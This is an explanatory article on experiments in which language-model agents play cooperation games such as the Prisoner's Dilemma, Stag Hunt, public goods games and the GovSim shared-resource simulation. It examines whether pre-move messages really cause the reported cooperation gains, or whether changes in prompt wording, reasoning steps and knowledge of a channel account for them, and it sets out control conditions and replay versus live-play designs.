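# Do messages cause cooperation between language models? Confounds in cheap-talk experiments

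## Cheap talk and the games that language models play

In game theory, cheap talk is any message that is free to send, binds nobody and leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. A friend who says "I'm going to the Italian place tonight" is engaging in cheap talk, because she can still go somewhere else. Economists have studied such messages since the early 1980s, mainly to work out when a self-interested listener has reason to believe a self-interested speaker. More recently, researchers have asked a similar question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have several models play a simple game for points, let them exchange messages before each move in some runs, and count how often the players pick the action that is best for the group.

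Many of these studies report more cooperation with messages than without, and some of the gains are very large. The agents may cooperate more because they tell each other their plans and act on what they learn. But letting agents talk also adds instructions to the prompt, makes each model compose something before it acts, shows the model its own earlier words when it chooses, and reveals that the other players can speak. Any of these changes could affect a model's choice, and a plain comparison of games with and without talk cannot separate their effects. Whether messages cause cooperation also depends partly on the game, because a believable message gives a self-interested player a reason to cooperate in only some games.

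### How an experiment runs

The "agent" in these experiments is a language model that receives text (the prompt), returns text, and keeps nothing between calls. It has a record of earlier rounds only because the experimenters' program pastes that record into the next prompt.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, printed their prompts, so their four-player game makes a convenient example. One round with communication goes like this:

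1. The program sends each agent a prompt with its player number, the payoffs, the history so far and the instruction to maximise its own score.
2. The same prompt tells the agent to broadcast a single word to the group and explains that the word is non-binding. The agent writes out its reasoning and then its word.
3. The program collects the four words and pastes them into a second prompt, which repeats the payoffs and the history.
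4. The agent reasons again, this time about the words it has received, and chooses one of two actions.
5. The program works out the points and adds both words and actions to the history for the next round.

In the no-message condition, which serves as the comparison group, each agent gets one prompt per round containing the rules and the past actions, and must reply with its reasoning and an action. The message condition differs only by adding a communication phase, which consists of the extra instructions, the call to write a message and the display of the messages received.

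Programs usually query the models one after another, so the talk is simultaneous only if the second speaker can't read the first speaker's message before writing its own. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ensured this by revealing the two messages together after both players had written. Each agent wrote its sentence from the history of previous rounds alone.

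The history also makes effects compound. If a message leads one agent to cooperate in round one, the others see that action in round two and may respond to it, whatever anyone says in that round. By round ten, the difference between the two conditions includes both the effect of the messages and everything that followed from the early moves.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the experiments use one of three games or a close variant. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Madmoun and Lahlou use the same four payoffs as Lorè and colleagues. The table shows the points "you" receive.

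| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because defection earns more either way, game theorists say it dominates. Two players who care only about their own points therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game is a social dilemma if every player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

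A player's best move therefore doesn't depend on what they expect their partner to do. Even if a message changes that expectation from certain defection to certain cooperation, the best reply is still to defect. Cheap talk should therefore not change how self-interested players act in a single round.

Repeating the game can make cooperation stable. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that each player cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. Continuing to cooperate earns 3 per round, or 3/(1−δ) in expectation. Defecting earns 5 once and then 1 per round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating therefore earns at least as much as defecting whenever δ is at least one half. Permanent defection is also stable, so the repeated game has several stable outcomes, and talk might help the players settle on a good one. If the players know which round is the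 last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Whether a prompt discloses the number of rounds therefore matters. Lorè and colleagues ran ten rounds and did not tell the agents how many there would be.

### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is risky but can be in a player's own interest. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag while anyone else hunts hare gets 0.

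Let *q* be the chance that all three others hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 10*q* points on average, while hunting hare always earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if *q* exceeds 0.3. If the three others decide independently and each hunts stag with probability *p*, then *q* is *p* cubed, and *p* has to exceed about 0.67. Stag earns an average of 2.16 points at *p* = 0.6, which is worse than hare, and 3.43 at *p* = 0.7, which is better.

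"Everyone hunts stag" and "everyone hunts hare" are both Nash equilibria, meaning no player can gain by changing their choice alone. The stag hunt is a coordination game because it has several stable outcomes and each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

### The public goods game

A public goods game extends the logic of the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group and to amounts. Each of *N* players receives 20 tokens and contributes some number *c* of them to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m* and divides it equally, so that a player ends the round with

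20 − *c* + (*m*/*N*) × (total contributions).

A player who contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back *m*/*N*, while the group as a whole gets *m*. The game is a social dilemma only if *m*/*N* is below 1, so that each player earns more by keeping the token, and *m* is above 1, so that the group earns more if the token is contributed.

The published designs differ in how close they are to those limits. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, used five players and a multiplier of 1.6, which returns 0.32 of each contributed token to its owner. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5.0 to the group, so players have less reason to free-ride and the group loses much more when they do. Madmoun and Lahlou ran four players at multipliers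 of 1.6 and 4.0. At 4.0, *m*/*N* is exactly 1, so there is no dilemma because a contributor gets the whole token back and would gain nothing by keeping it.

Their game also had a punishment stage, in which a player could spend one token to take three from another player. At the 1.6 multiplier, a player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them all, but loses that gain if the others spend four tokens on punishment. A player who expects to be punished for keeping tokens may therefore contribute for entirely selfish reasons. It is less clear whether the others would punish, since they would have to spend their own tokens to do it.

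### What messages can do in theory

The modern theory of cheap talk starts with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The paper models a sender who knows something a receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. If the sender wants the receiver to overestimate slightly, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth. An exact figure would not be credible, because the receiver would correct for the exaggeration and the sender would then exaggerate more.

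In a simple case, the hidden quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be *b* too high, and each loses by the square of the distance from their ideal. If *b* is below 1/4, the words "low" and "high" can carry meaning, with the boundary between them at 1/2 − 2*b*. If *b* is larger, nothing the sender says is believable. More generally, Crawford and Sobel showed that talk becomes more informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences move closer together.

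None of the three games above contains a hidden fact of this sort. Every player knows the payoffs but not what the others are about to do. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied talk about intentions among firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that free, non-binding announcements help the firms avoid entering at the same time, but cannot produce complete coordination if there is even a small conflict over who gets the market.

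In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) later set out two tests for whether a statement of intent is credible. A statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two colleagues want to have dinner together and do not much care where. If one tells the other, "I'm off to Eatery 2", her statement passes both tests. He will go there if he believes her, so she will want to go there too, and she has no reason to say it if she is heading elsewhere.

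In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate meets neither condition. The speaker wants her partner to cooperate whatever she intends to do, and being believed gives her no reason to keep the promise. Farrell and Rabin add that even a partner who believes the promise has no reason to cooperate in return.

In the Stag Hunt, a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, but whether it is also self-signalling depends on the payoffs, which vary between versions of the game. Farrell and Rabin discuss an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann in which two stag hunters get 9 each, two rabbit hunters get 7 each, and a lone rabbit hunter gets 8 because she has no competition. A player who plans to hunt rabbits therefore still gains if the other hunts stag. She would promise to hunt stag whatever she planned to do, so Aumann concluded that the promise is worthless. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged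 the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would help a good deal anyway.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, tested the disagreement with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Half played a version in which a player who chooses the safe option is indifferent to what the other does, and half played Aumann's version. In the sessions with talk, each person completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before acting. Talk raised coordination on the better outcome from 2% to 70% in the first version, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in Aumann's. People announced the risky option about equally often in both versions, but when both players had announced it, they followed through more than 96% of the time in the first version and less than half the time in Aumann's.

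The language-model studies use both kinds of Stag Hunt. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, a hare hunter always gets 3, the version in which people responded strongly to talk. In Lorè and colleagues' two-player game, a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise, so Aumann's objection applies. Because of this difference, results from the two games would not be interchangeable even if the models and prompts were the same.

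### Babbling

Every cheap-talk game also has what economists call a babbling equilibrium. If the listener ignores all messages, the speaker may as well say anything, and the listener is then right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin note that this equilibrium always exists, though they think it absurd as a prediction where people share a language and have no reason to lie. In some games, babbling is the only kind of equilibrium. The lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare include the example of a sender who always wants the same action from the receiver, and a player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is in that position.

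Babbling provides a useful baseline for experiments, because players who ignore messages should behave exactly as they would without them. This baseline needs care with language models. A person can decide to disregard a noise, but a language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, so text with no strategic meaning may still shift the probabilities of its actions. Lorè and colleagues note that messages might convey intent, but that text might also sharpen the model's action probabilities or anchor it to a course of action. A difference between the message and no-message conditions therefore shows that something in the communication phase had an effect, but that effect may not come from the agents exchanging information.

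### Why the same gain can need different explanations

In a Stag Hunt, an increase in cooperation after talk can be explained without kindness or irrationality. The messages raise each player's estimate that the others will hunt stag, and once that estimate crosses the threshold, hunting stag becomes the selfish choice. *Communication in coordination games*, an experimental study from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found something close to this in people. It reports that in a game with a less risky alternative, two-way talk always led to the efficient outcome, while one-way talk did not.

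Because of the same threshold, the size of the gain in cooperation is a poor guide to its cause. If four players each put the others' chance of hunting stag at 0.65, none of them hunts it, and at 0.70 all of them do. A small rise in that estimate can therefore take a group from no cooperation to full cooperation. The messages received could cause the rise, but so could a friendlier prompt or extra reasoning about teamwork.

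Messages cannot raise cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by changing what a player expects its partner to do, because defecting scores more points whatever the partner does. One possible explanation for a gain is that the players value more than points, as people clearly often do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of humans playing the repeated game against an AI partner, describes communication as one of the strongest facilitators of cooperation in social dilemmas among humans. Farrell and Rabin suggest in a footnote that people with moderate stakes really treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as a coordination game, because mutual cooperation is satisfying in itself and each wants to cooperate if the other does. A model trained on human writing could reproduce that pattern, even when instructed to maximise its own score. Alternatively, the model may be inconsistent in working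 out its best move, in which case any added text could change the result. In a repeated dilemma, messages can also raise cooperation for a legitimate strategic reason, since a player's move now can affect how its partner plays in future rounds.

To interpret results from a public goods game, one has to look at its parameters first. When *m*/*N* equals 1, a selfish player is indifferent between contributing and keeping, so even a slight nudge can change contributions a lot. If the game has a punishment stage, messages may work through threats, and more cooperation may not make anyone better off. At the 1.6 multiplier, Madmoun and Lahlou found that communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% while average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of the agents who signalled cooperation. But exploitation only redistributes tokens within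 the group, and every contributed token increases the group's total, so the drop in the average must come from punishment.

The type of game does not reliably predict how messages affect language models. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of message on four models in four games. Structured messages changed the payoffs in most cases, but without a predictable pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), when the models could talk, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick sustained cooperation better, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o generally cooperated slightly less.

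The messages do not always read like promises. Communication reduced war overall in the conflict game of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), yet 48.6% of the public messages from OpenAI's GPT-5 contained open language of dominance or pre-emption, compared with 0.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet. This makes it hard to assume that the agents cooperated because they had reassured one another, though the content of the messages may still have mattered, since threats can also keep the peace.

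### The size of the reported gains

The headline figures below come from different games and measure different things. Seyedin and colleagues, for instance, count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token out of 20 scores the same as one that gives all 20.

- In a four-player Stag Hunt with one-word messages, Madmoun and Lahlou report a rise in cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.
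- In a five-player public goods game, Seyedin and colleagues report a rise from 59% to 92% on average, and from 4.5% to 95% for xAI's Grok 3.
- In four repeated two-player games, Lorè and colleagues report that small open models chose the mutually beneficial action 18 to 23 percentage points more often.
- In a simulation of shared fisheries, pastures and rivers, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, report that communication reduced overuse of the resource by 21%.

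## What a communication phase changes and which controls separate the changes

The usual evidence that talk helps comes from comparing runs with and without a communication phase. Piatti and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with GovSim, their shared-resource simulation. The models they used are now old, but their published prompts and results are detailed enough to show what else removing the communication phase may change.

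In GovSim's fishery, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program removes the fish and reveals what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons and the fishery collapses. The agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. The pasture and river versions use the same arithmetic for grass and clean water.

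Piatti and colleagues removed the chat for the four models that had lasted all 12 months in more than a tenth of their runs. They report that agents without it overused the resource by 22% (21% in the paper's introduction). Across the results in their appendix, overuse, the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit, averages 23.6% with the chat and 45.0% without it. The reported 22% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and overuse almost doubled.

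Removing the chat affected outcomes less than that suggests. The resource lasted about one month less and each agent collected about four units less in total, but neither difference was statistically significant. One model, Qwen-110B, overused the resource less without the chat in all three scenarios, and its overuse rate in the pasture scenario fell from 57% to 25%.

### What else may have gone with the chat

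Every GovSim prompt begins with the rules, which include a monthly chance to talk that agents can use to "negotiate and persuade others". An agent therefore reads about persuasion before its first catch, when nobody has spoken yet.

After each chat, the program prompts every agent to write down anything it needs to remember for its planning. The program adds the note to the agent's memories and can include it in later prompts. In one printed example, an agent noted that the community agreed on a limit of 10 tons per person. Agents that never talk don't write these notes, so they miss a planning step as well as the messages.

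The chat also includes the catch report, which a mayor with lines written by the program delivers at the start of the conversation. Knowing what everyone caught can itself affect cooperation. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, found that people's cooperation in a shared-resource experiment depended on what they knew about each other's actions. When they could talk, limiting that information made it harder for them to develop effective rules. In describing their silent runs, Piatti and colleagues do not specify whether the agents still received the catch report or still read the sentences about persuasion.

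GovSim's agents harvest before they talk, so the first month offers a partial check on whether messages cause the differences between runs with and without the chat. In the river version with the chat, agents running on Claude 3 Opus used up all the clean water in the first month of every run. Without the chat, they lasted 3.8 months on average. Messages cannot explain this gap, because the agents in the chat runs had not yet sent any when the river collapsed. The gap could come from a difference in the rules or from chance. The runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so five runs that begin identically provide less evidence than five independent trials.

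Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) later re-ran the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, but neither of the two claims they set out to check was about the effect of removing the chat.

### Why transcripts do not settle the cause

Another kind of evidence is the content of the agents' messages. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every remark into one of eight categories, which they grouped into three. On average, 54% of remarks were negotiation, 45% information and 1% about relationships, such as excuses or punishment. (The paper's introduction gives 62% for negotiation, which matches the average of the appendix tables.) One of the researchers labelled 100 remarks by hand, and 72% of those labels agreed with the model's. The categories are also hard to separate. Proposing a solution counts as information and trying to build consensus counts as negotiation,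 but "let's each take 10 tons" does both.

Even a perfect classification of the messages would not show that they changed anyone's catch, because a single disposition in the model can produce both a friendly message and a cooperative act. For example, a model that works out that 10 tons each is sustainable will probably propose that limit in the chat and keep to it when fishing, but it might have kept to it without the chat.

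Piatti and colleagues' tests make this a realistic possibility. They asked each model to calculate how much each agent could take without shrinking the resource. Differences in accuracy on two versions of this question accounted for 76% and 82% of the variation in how long the models sustained the resource. A model that does this calculation well should make both sensible proposals and sensible catches.

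GPT-4o could do the calculation with or without the chat, yet its overuse in the fishery rose from 0.35% to 31.7% when the chat was removed. Something in the communication phase led the model to use this ability, but that could have been another agent's proposal, the agent's own proposal or the note it wrote afterwards.

Checking whether an agent's action matches the message it received, instead of the one it sent, does not rule out a common cause. GovSim's five agents run on the same model and read nearly the same prompt, so whatever makes one agent propose restraint may make another practise it. The sender's message would then predict the receiver's action even if the receiver never saw the message.

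The content of the agents' messages makes the problem worse. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared people with language models in a shared-resource setting and found that the models devoted a larger share of their messages to their own planned actions, while people asked more questions. If an agent has already settled on a plan, its announcement will match its action even if nobody reads it.

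*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2027) uses two terms from earlier research on communicating agents. Positive signalling means that a message depends on something about the sender, and positive listening means that the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. A transcript can provide evidence of signalling, but an experimenter can show listening only by changing the message and checking whether the receiver acts differently.

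### Four components and their sum

A typical communication phase makes four changes:

- **W, wording:** the prompt contains extra or different text, such as a reference to the group or to persuasion.
- **R, reasoning:** the agent writes something before it acts, and may see its own words again when it chooses.
- **S, speaking partners:** the agent knows that the other players can speak to it.
- **M, message content:** the agent reads what they said.

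GovSim's catch report belongs to none of these. It is information about the game, and a fair comparison would give it to both groups.

Let *Y*(0) be the cooperation rate in the no-message condition, *Y*(W) the rate with only the wording changed, *Y*(WR) the rate with the wording changed and the writing step added, and so on. The total effect of the communication phase is then

*Y*(WRSM) − *Y*(0) = [*Y*(W) − *Y*(0)] + [*Y*(WR) − *Y*(W)] + [*Y*(WRS) − *Y*(WR)] + [*Y*(WRSM) − *Y*(WRS)].

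Each bracket is the effect of adding one component to those already present. The equation always holds because the sum telescopes, meaning that each intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once.

Zhang and Emu used a shorter sum of this kind to study agents that solve problems together by passing each other internal numerical states instead of text. On a set of school mathematics problems, receiving such a message lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and switching to the correct message recovered 5.17 of those points. The total was near zero because two sizeable effects nearly cancelled. The same could happen in a cooperation game if, say, the wording made agents more competitive while the messages reassured them.

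The size of each bracket can depend on the order in which the components enter. In the four-player Stag Hunt from earlier, hunting stag is the better choice only if each of the other players does so with a probability above about 0.67. Suppose every agent initially estimates this probability at 0.60, friendlier wording adds 0.05 and a reassuring message adds another 0.05. Either change alone raises the estimate only to 0.65, so nobody hunts stag, but both together raise it to 0.70, so everybody does. The sum then attributes the whole rise from 0% to 100% to whichever change enters second.

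Neither answer is wrong. The two changes interact, and the amount of interaction is

*Y*(WM) − *Y*(W) − *Y*(M) + *Y*(0).

When the interaction between components is zero, each component has the same effect whichever comes first. In the Stag Hunt example, the interaction is 100 points. Components also interact in real models. Lorè and colleagues found that irrelevant text made Qwen 2.5's choices steadier when it stood alone but less steady when they labelled it as the partner's words.

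The Shapley value averages each component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. It gives each component a single share of the total effect, but it hides how the components interact and requires up to 16 conditions. Some of those conditions hardly make sense, such as receiving a partner's message without knowing that the partner can speak. It is usually more informative to report the order used and, where possible, to test the component of interest both with and without the others.

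### The ladder of controls

To estimate the bracketed terms, an experimenter needs conditions that include some components and leave out the others. These conditions can be ordered from no communication to real messages. Each has a flaw, because it is hard to change one thing about a conversation without changing how the agent understands the rest.

A **matched-wording control** mentions the group and the other players in the same tone and at the same length as the communication prompt, but offers no way to talk. Comparing it with the no-message condition estimates W. However, the influential sentence may be the one that announces the channel, and the control can't include that sentence without also telling the agent that others can speak. Stating that the players cannot talk isn't neutral either, since an agent may read this as a sign that the game is competitive.

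**A private note.** The agent writes a message or plan that nobody else receives. The difference between this condition and matched wording estimates R. But people write differently for themselves than for an audience, and models may too. An agent writing to a partner is more likely to make a promise, while one writing a private plan may work out why defecting gives a higher payoff. In that case, the control measures the effect of a different piece of writing. Asking for a note in the style of a message to the partner makes the writing more similar, but also brings back the idea of a listening partner.

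**An announced channel with empty messages.** Every agent writes a message and knows that the others can do so, but receives a blank. Compared with the private note, this adds S. Because an agent knows that its partners could have written something, it may take a blank as a refusal to promise cooperation, or conclude that the system is broken. One alternative is to tell the agents that they will see the messages only after they have acted. They then know that their partners are writing and that their own messages will be read, but have no content to respond to when they act. This works in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the delayed messages would reach the agents before their next move.

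**Dummy text.** The agent sees text unrelated to the game in place of a message. Comparing this condition with an empty message shows whether the presence of any text matters. If the text is formatted as a message from the partner, the agent has to make sense of a partner who answers a question about cooperation with, for example, a remark about the weather. Without that formatting, the text no longer looks like a message. In experiments with people, participants can chat about an unrelated topic, which is a more natural form of the same control.

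In the **scrambled-words** control, the program shuffles the words of a real message. This keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the word order, so the difference in cooperation between scrambled and intact messages estimates what word order adds. The control removes too little if the model can still read the message, as it often can with "cooperate will I", and it removes nothing from the one-word messages in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments. A long message may become garbled enough to suggest a malfunction. Meaningless input can also affect cooperation itself. When Buscemi and colleagues injected random sequences into their games, cooperation eroded even between two agents with cooperative personalities. Zhang and Emu use noise and scrambling only as diagnostic checks, and base their main comparisons on messages that a model actually produced.

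**A message from another game.** The agent reads a message that the same model wrote in a different run. The message has a natural style and a plausible tone, but it is unrelated to this partner's plans or this game's history. The difference in cooperation between this condition and the one with the partner's actual message therefore estimates the effect of information specific to the current exchange.

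The results of swapping messages are easy to misread in cooperation games, because most of the messages may say much the same thing. If nearly every agent writes "let's both cooperate", swapping them barely changes the content. A small difference in cooperation would then show that the messages are interchangeable, not that their content has no effect. A swapped message can also contradict what happened in the game, for instance by thanking an agent for cooperation that never occurred.

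A swapped message still affects the receiver, so it is not equivalent to no message. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a study of models answering questions with a helper, a message about a different question changed between 4% and 30% of the receiving model's answers.

In a **paraphrase control**, another model or a person rewrites the message to keep its meaning. If cooperation stays the same, the exact words were probably not responsible. However, the rewrite may weaken or strengthen the commitment. "I will cooperate" and "I'm inclined to cooperate" are close in meaning, but a careful partner should trust them to different degrees.

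**The real message.** This is ordinary play with the whole communication phase in place.

Zhang and Emu add a control that this ladder lacks, replacing the sender's message with one that the receiver wrote itself using a similar amount of computation. On the school mathematics problems, the sender's message beat a message about another problem by 5.17 points but did not beat the receiver's own. So the content was useful, but there was no evidence that it had to come from another agent. Unlike the solution to a mathematics problem, a partner's intentions are in principle known only to the partner. But when all the players run on one model, an agent may be able to predict its partner's message by writing its own.

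Some published experiments compare two kinds of communication, which holds more fixed than comparing communication with silence. In the public goods game of Seyedin and colleagues, the cooperation rate was 92% with public messages but 70% when agents could send only private ones. The rate for Google's Gemini fell from 55.5% with no communication to 31.5% with private messages alone. Agents in both the public and private versions write messages and know that others can too, so the extra writing alone is unlikely to explain the large difference in results. The comparison still doesn't separate the effects of message content, the prompt's description of the channel, and who can read the messages.

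### A worked example

All the cooperation rates in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter runs a one-shot game under five conditions.

| Condition | Components present | Invented cooperation rate | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | None | 30% | |
| Matched wording | W | 38% | +8 |
| Private note | W, R | 50% | +12 |
| Empty messages | W, R, S | 57% | +7 |
| Real messages | W, R, S, M | 80% | +23 |

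In a plain comparison, communication would appear to raise cooperation by 50 percentage points. On the ladder, received messages account for 23 of those points, and the other 27 come from changes that would have occurred even if no model had received a message.

The 23-point gain depends on using empty messages as the baseline. Suppose the experimenter also tries four kinds of replacement text, and cooperation is 51% with partner-formatted dummy text, 60% with scrambled words, 70% with messages from another game and 79% with paraphrases. The gain from real messages is then 29 points over dummy text but only 10 over messages from another game. Cooperation is 6 points higher with empty messages than with dummy text, perhaps because the agents treat nonsense from a partner as a worse sign than silence. Of the 23 points gained over empty messages, 13 come from receiving a typical friendly message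 and 10 depend on its coming from this partner in this game.

To see how much the order matters, the experimenter removes the writing step, so the agents only read messages from partners who do write. Suppose they cooperate 45% of the time when the messages are empty and 75% when they are real. Message content now adds 30 points instead of 23. Restoring the writing step last raises cooperation from 75% to 80%, a gain of 5 points instead of 12. The total is still 50 points (8 + 7 + 30 + 5). In this invented example, the effects of writing and reading a message partly overlap, so each adds less when the other is already present.

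Separating the components also takes much more data than detecting the total. With 100 independent decisions per condition, a difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. That is small enough to detect the 50-point total, but not the 7-point effect of knowing that others can speak. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,200 decisions per condition. Ten rounds of one game don't count as ten independent decisions, because each round influences the next.

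### Replay and live play

Once the experimenter has chosen a replacement message, there are two ways to test it, and they answer different questions. Replay along a fixed history takes a recorded game, stops just before a decision, changes only the current message and asks the model to choose again. Averaged over many recorded decisions, the replay effect is

*P*(cooperate | history, real message) − *P*(cooperate | same history, replacement).

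Live play runs whole games under each condition and compares their cooperation rates, so effects can compound from round to round.

Lorè and colleagues used replay on 38,400 decisions from games in which agents had talked. For each decision, they tried several versions of the current message and recorded the probability the model assigned to each action, instead of sampling one action. The comparison is precise because the versions differ only in the message and there is no sampling noise.

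Replay is precise, but it leaves out feedback between rounds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reassuring message raises the chance of cooperating by 5 percentage points in any single decision, and that each extra point of cooperation in one round adds 0.8 points in the next because players tend to reciprocate. In live play, the difference between the conditions is 5 points in round one, 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 in round two and 12.2 in round three. By round ten it is about 22, and the average over all ten rounds is 16. Replay would correctly measure the 5-point effect on a single decision, while live play would correctly measure the 16-point average effect, which includes feedback.

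Lorè and colleagues found a gap of this kind for IBM's Granite, though they measured how often agents changed their action between rounds, not how often they cooperated. In live play, allowing talk lowered the rate of these changes by 73.5 percentage points. In replay, deleting the latest message changed the rate by less than one point. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the live effect probably depends on earlier messages, the agents' own words, the accumulated interaction or some combination of these.

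Deleting the latest message in a replay does not recreate the no-message condition, because the prompt still contains the earlier messages and the actions that followed from them. If talk has already produced several rounds of cooperation, the next message may have little effect, even though the first was decisive. Replay can also put an agent in a situation that rarely arises in live play, such as a long record of friendly cooperation followed by nonsense from its partner.

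Live play avoids these problems, but it cannot show which round's message made the difference. Experimenters can combine the two methods by replaying a game up to a chosen round, changing one message there and letting the agents play on. The two methods estimate the same thing in the first round, because there is no history yet, so first-round choices are often the easiest to interpret.

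## Prompt wording that differs between the two conditions

The extra wording in a communication phase can encourage cooperation or warn against it. Madmoun and Lahlou added a one-word channel to a four-player Stag Hunt, and mixed groups went from no cooperation to nearly full cooperation. Their paper includes the full prompts, so readers can check what else changed in the wording.

### The Stag Hunt prompts line by line

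The table sets the silent agents' single prompt beside the two that talking agents read each round.

| Line | Silent prompt | Message-writing prompt | Action prompt after messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Own score "over all rounds" | Own score, plus a message that helps "coordinate with others" | Own score |
| Length of game | 10 rounds | Not stated | Not stated |
| How players choose | "Secretly and simultaneously" | Not stated | Not stated |
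| Label for hare | "The safe, low-risk outcome" | None | "The safe, low-risk outcome" |
| History shown | Actions | Words and actions | Words and actions |
| What to reason about | Includes "the risk of coordination failure" | Which word will "convince others to coordinate" | Whether the words "signal an intent to cooperate" or are a trick |

The two prompts that ask for an action describe the payoffs identically. Both call hare safe, which probably makes it more attractive, but wording shared by both conditions cannot directly explain the gap between them.

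The instructions for reasoning are a likelier cause. The models write out their reasoning before they act, so whatever the prompt tells them to consider ends up in the text that leads to the action. Silent agents were told to analyse the potential reward, the others' likely moves and the risk of coordination failure. Naming that risk probably favours hare. Talking agents were told to ask whether the messages showed an intent to cooperate. The silent prompt doesn't use the word "cooperate", which presents stag as the cooperative choice. Talking agents also had to ask whether the messages were a trick, which pushes them towards hare, even though a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by luring others to the stag.

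The announced length could raise or lower cooperation. A failed attempt at stag leaves a player 3 points worse off than hunting hare, while a successful one earns 7 extra points in every round the group keeps it up. Ten rounds therefore give a patient agent a good reason to try, but also time to wait and see what the others do. According to the paper's appendix, the Stag Hunt actually lasted three rounds, which fits the average of 30.0 points in groups that coordinated perfectly. If the silent agents read the prompt as printed, they expected seven more rounds than they got, and a group that would have tried for the stag after round three never had the chance.

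The word "secretly" is a smaller difference. It may suggest that players cannot count on each other, which favours choosing hare. The reference to the score over all rounds, however, favours patience, and so perhaps choosing stag.

The message-writing prompt most clearly encourages cooperation. It gives agents the goal of coordinating, and because hunting hare requires no coordination, accepting that goal more or less means accepting hunting stag. However, the action prompt repeats the player number, the rules and the history, which suggests that the program sent it as a new call without the earlier prompt. If so, agents no longer see the coordination goal when they choose an action, and the goal can affect their choice only through the messages it led them to write. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

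This makes it hard to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the messages' content. If the goal leads four agents to write "stag", and reading "stag" leads them to hunt it, then the messages do cause the cooperation, but the agents wrote them because of the experimenters' instruction. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the models understand the strategic value of communication without training on the task, but they had already explained in the prompt what the message was for.

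Madmoun and Lahlou report no run in which silent and talking agents read matched wording. The silent prompt does not seem to prevent cooperation, since groups made up of two pairs from the same model families hunted stag 52.2% of the time without messages. But in a Stag Hunt, a small change in expectations can change what a whole group does, so the wording could have a large effect even though each difference looks minor.

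### The control they ran on lessons

The same paper includes a suitable control for a different treatment. Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether agents would do better in a ten-round public goods game with punishment if they first played a series of simpler games. After each of these games, Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and wrote a short strategic lesson, which the program put at the top of the agents' next prompts. Agents that went through the full series did worse, averaging 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for agents that skipped it.

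Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether the games or the lessons had lowered payoffs by keeping the series of games and replacing the lessons with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully". The average payoff rose to 251.1 tokens. They also classified the agents' reasoning and found that pessimism carried over from earlier games fell from 62% of cases to under 5%. The content of the lessons had evidently made the agents expect betrayal.

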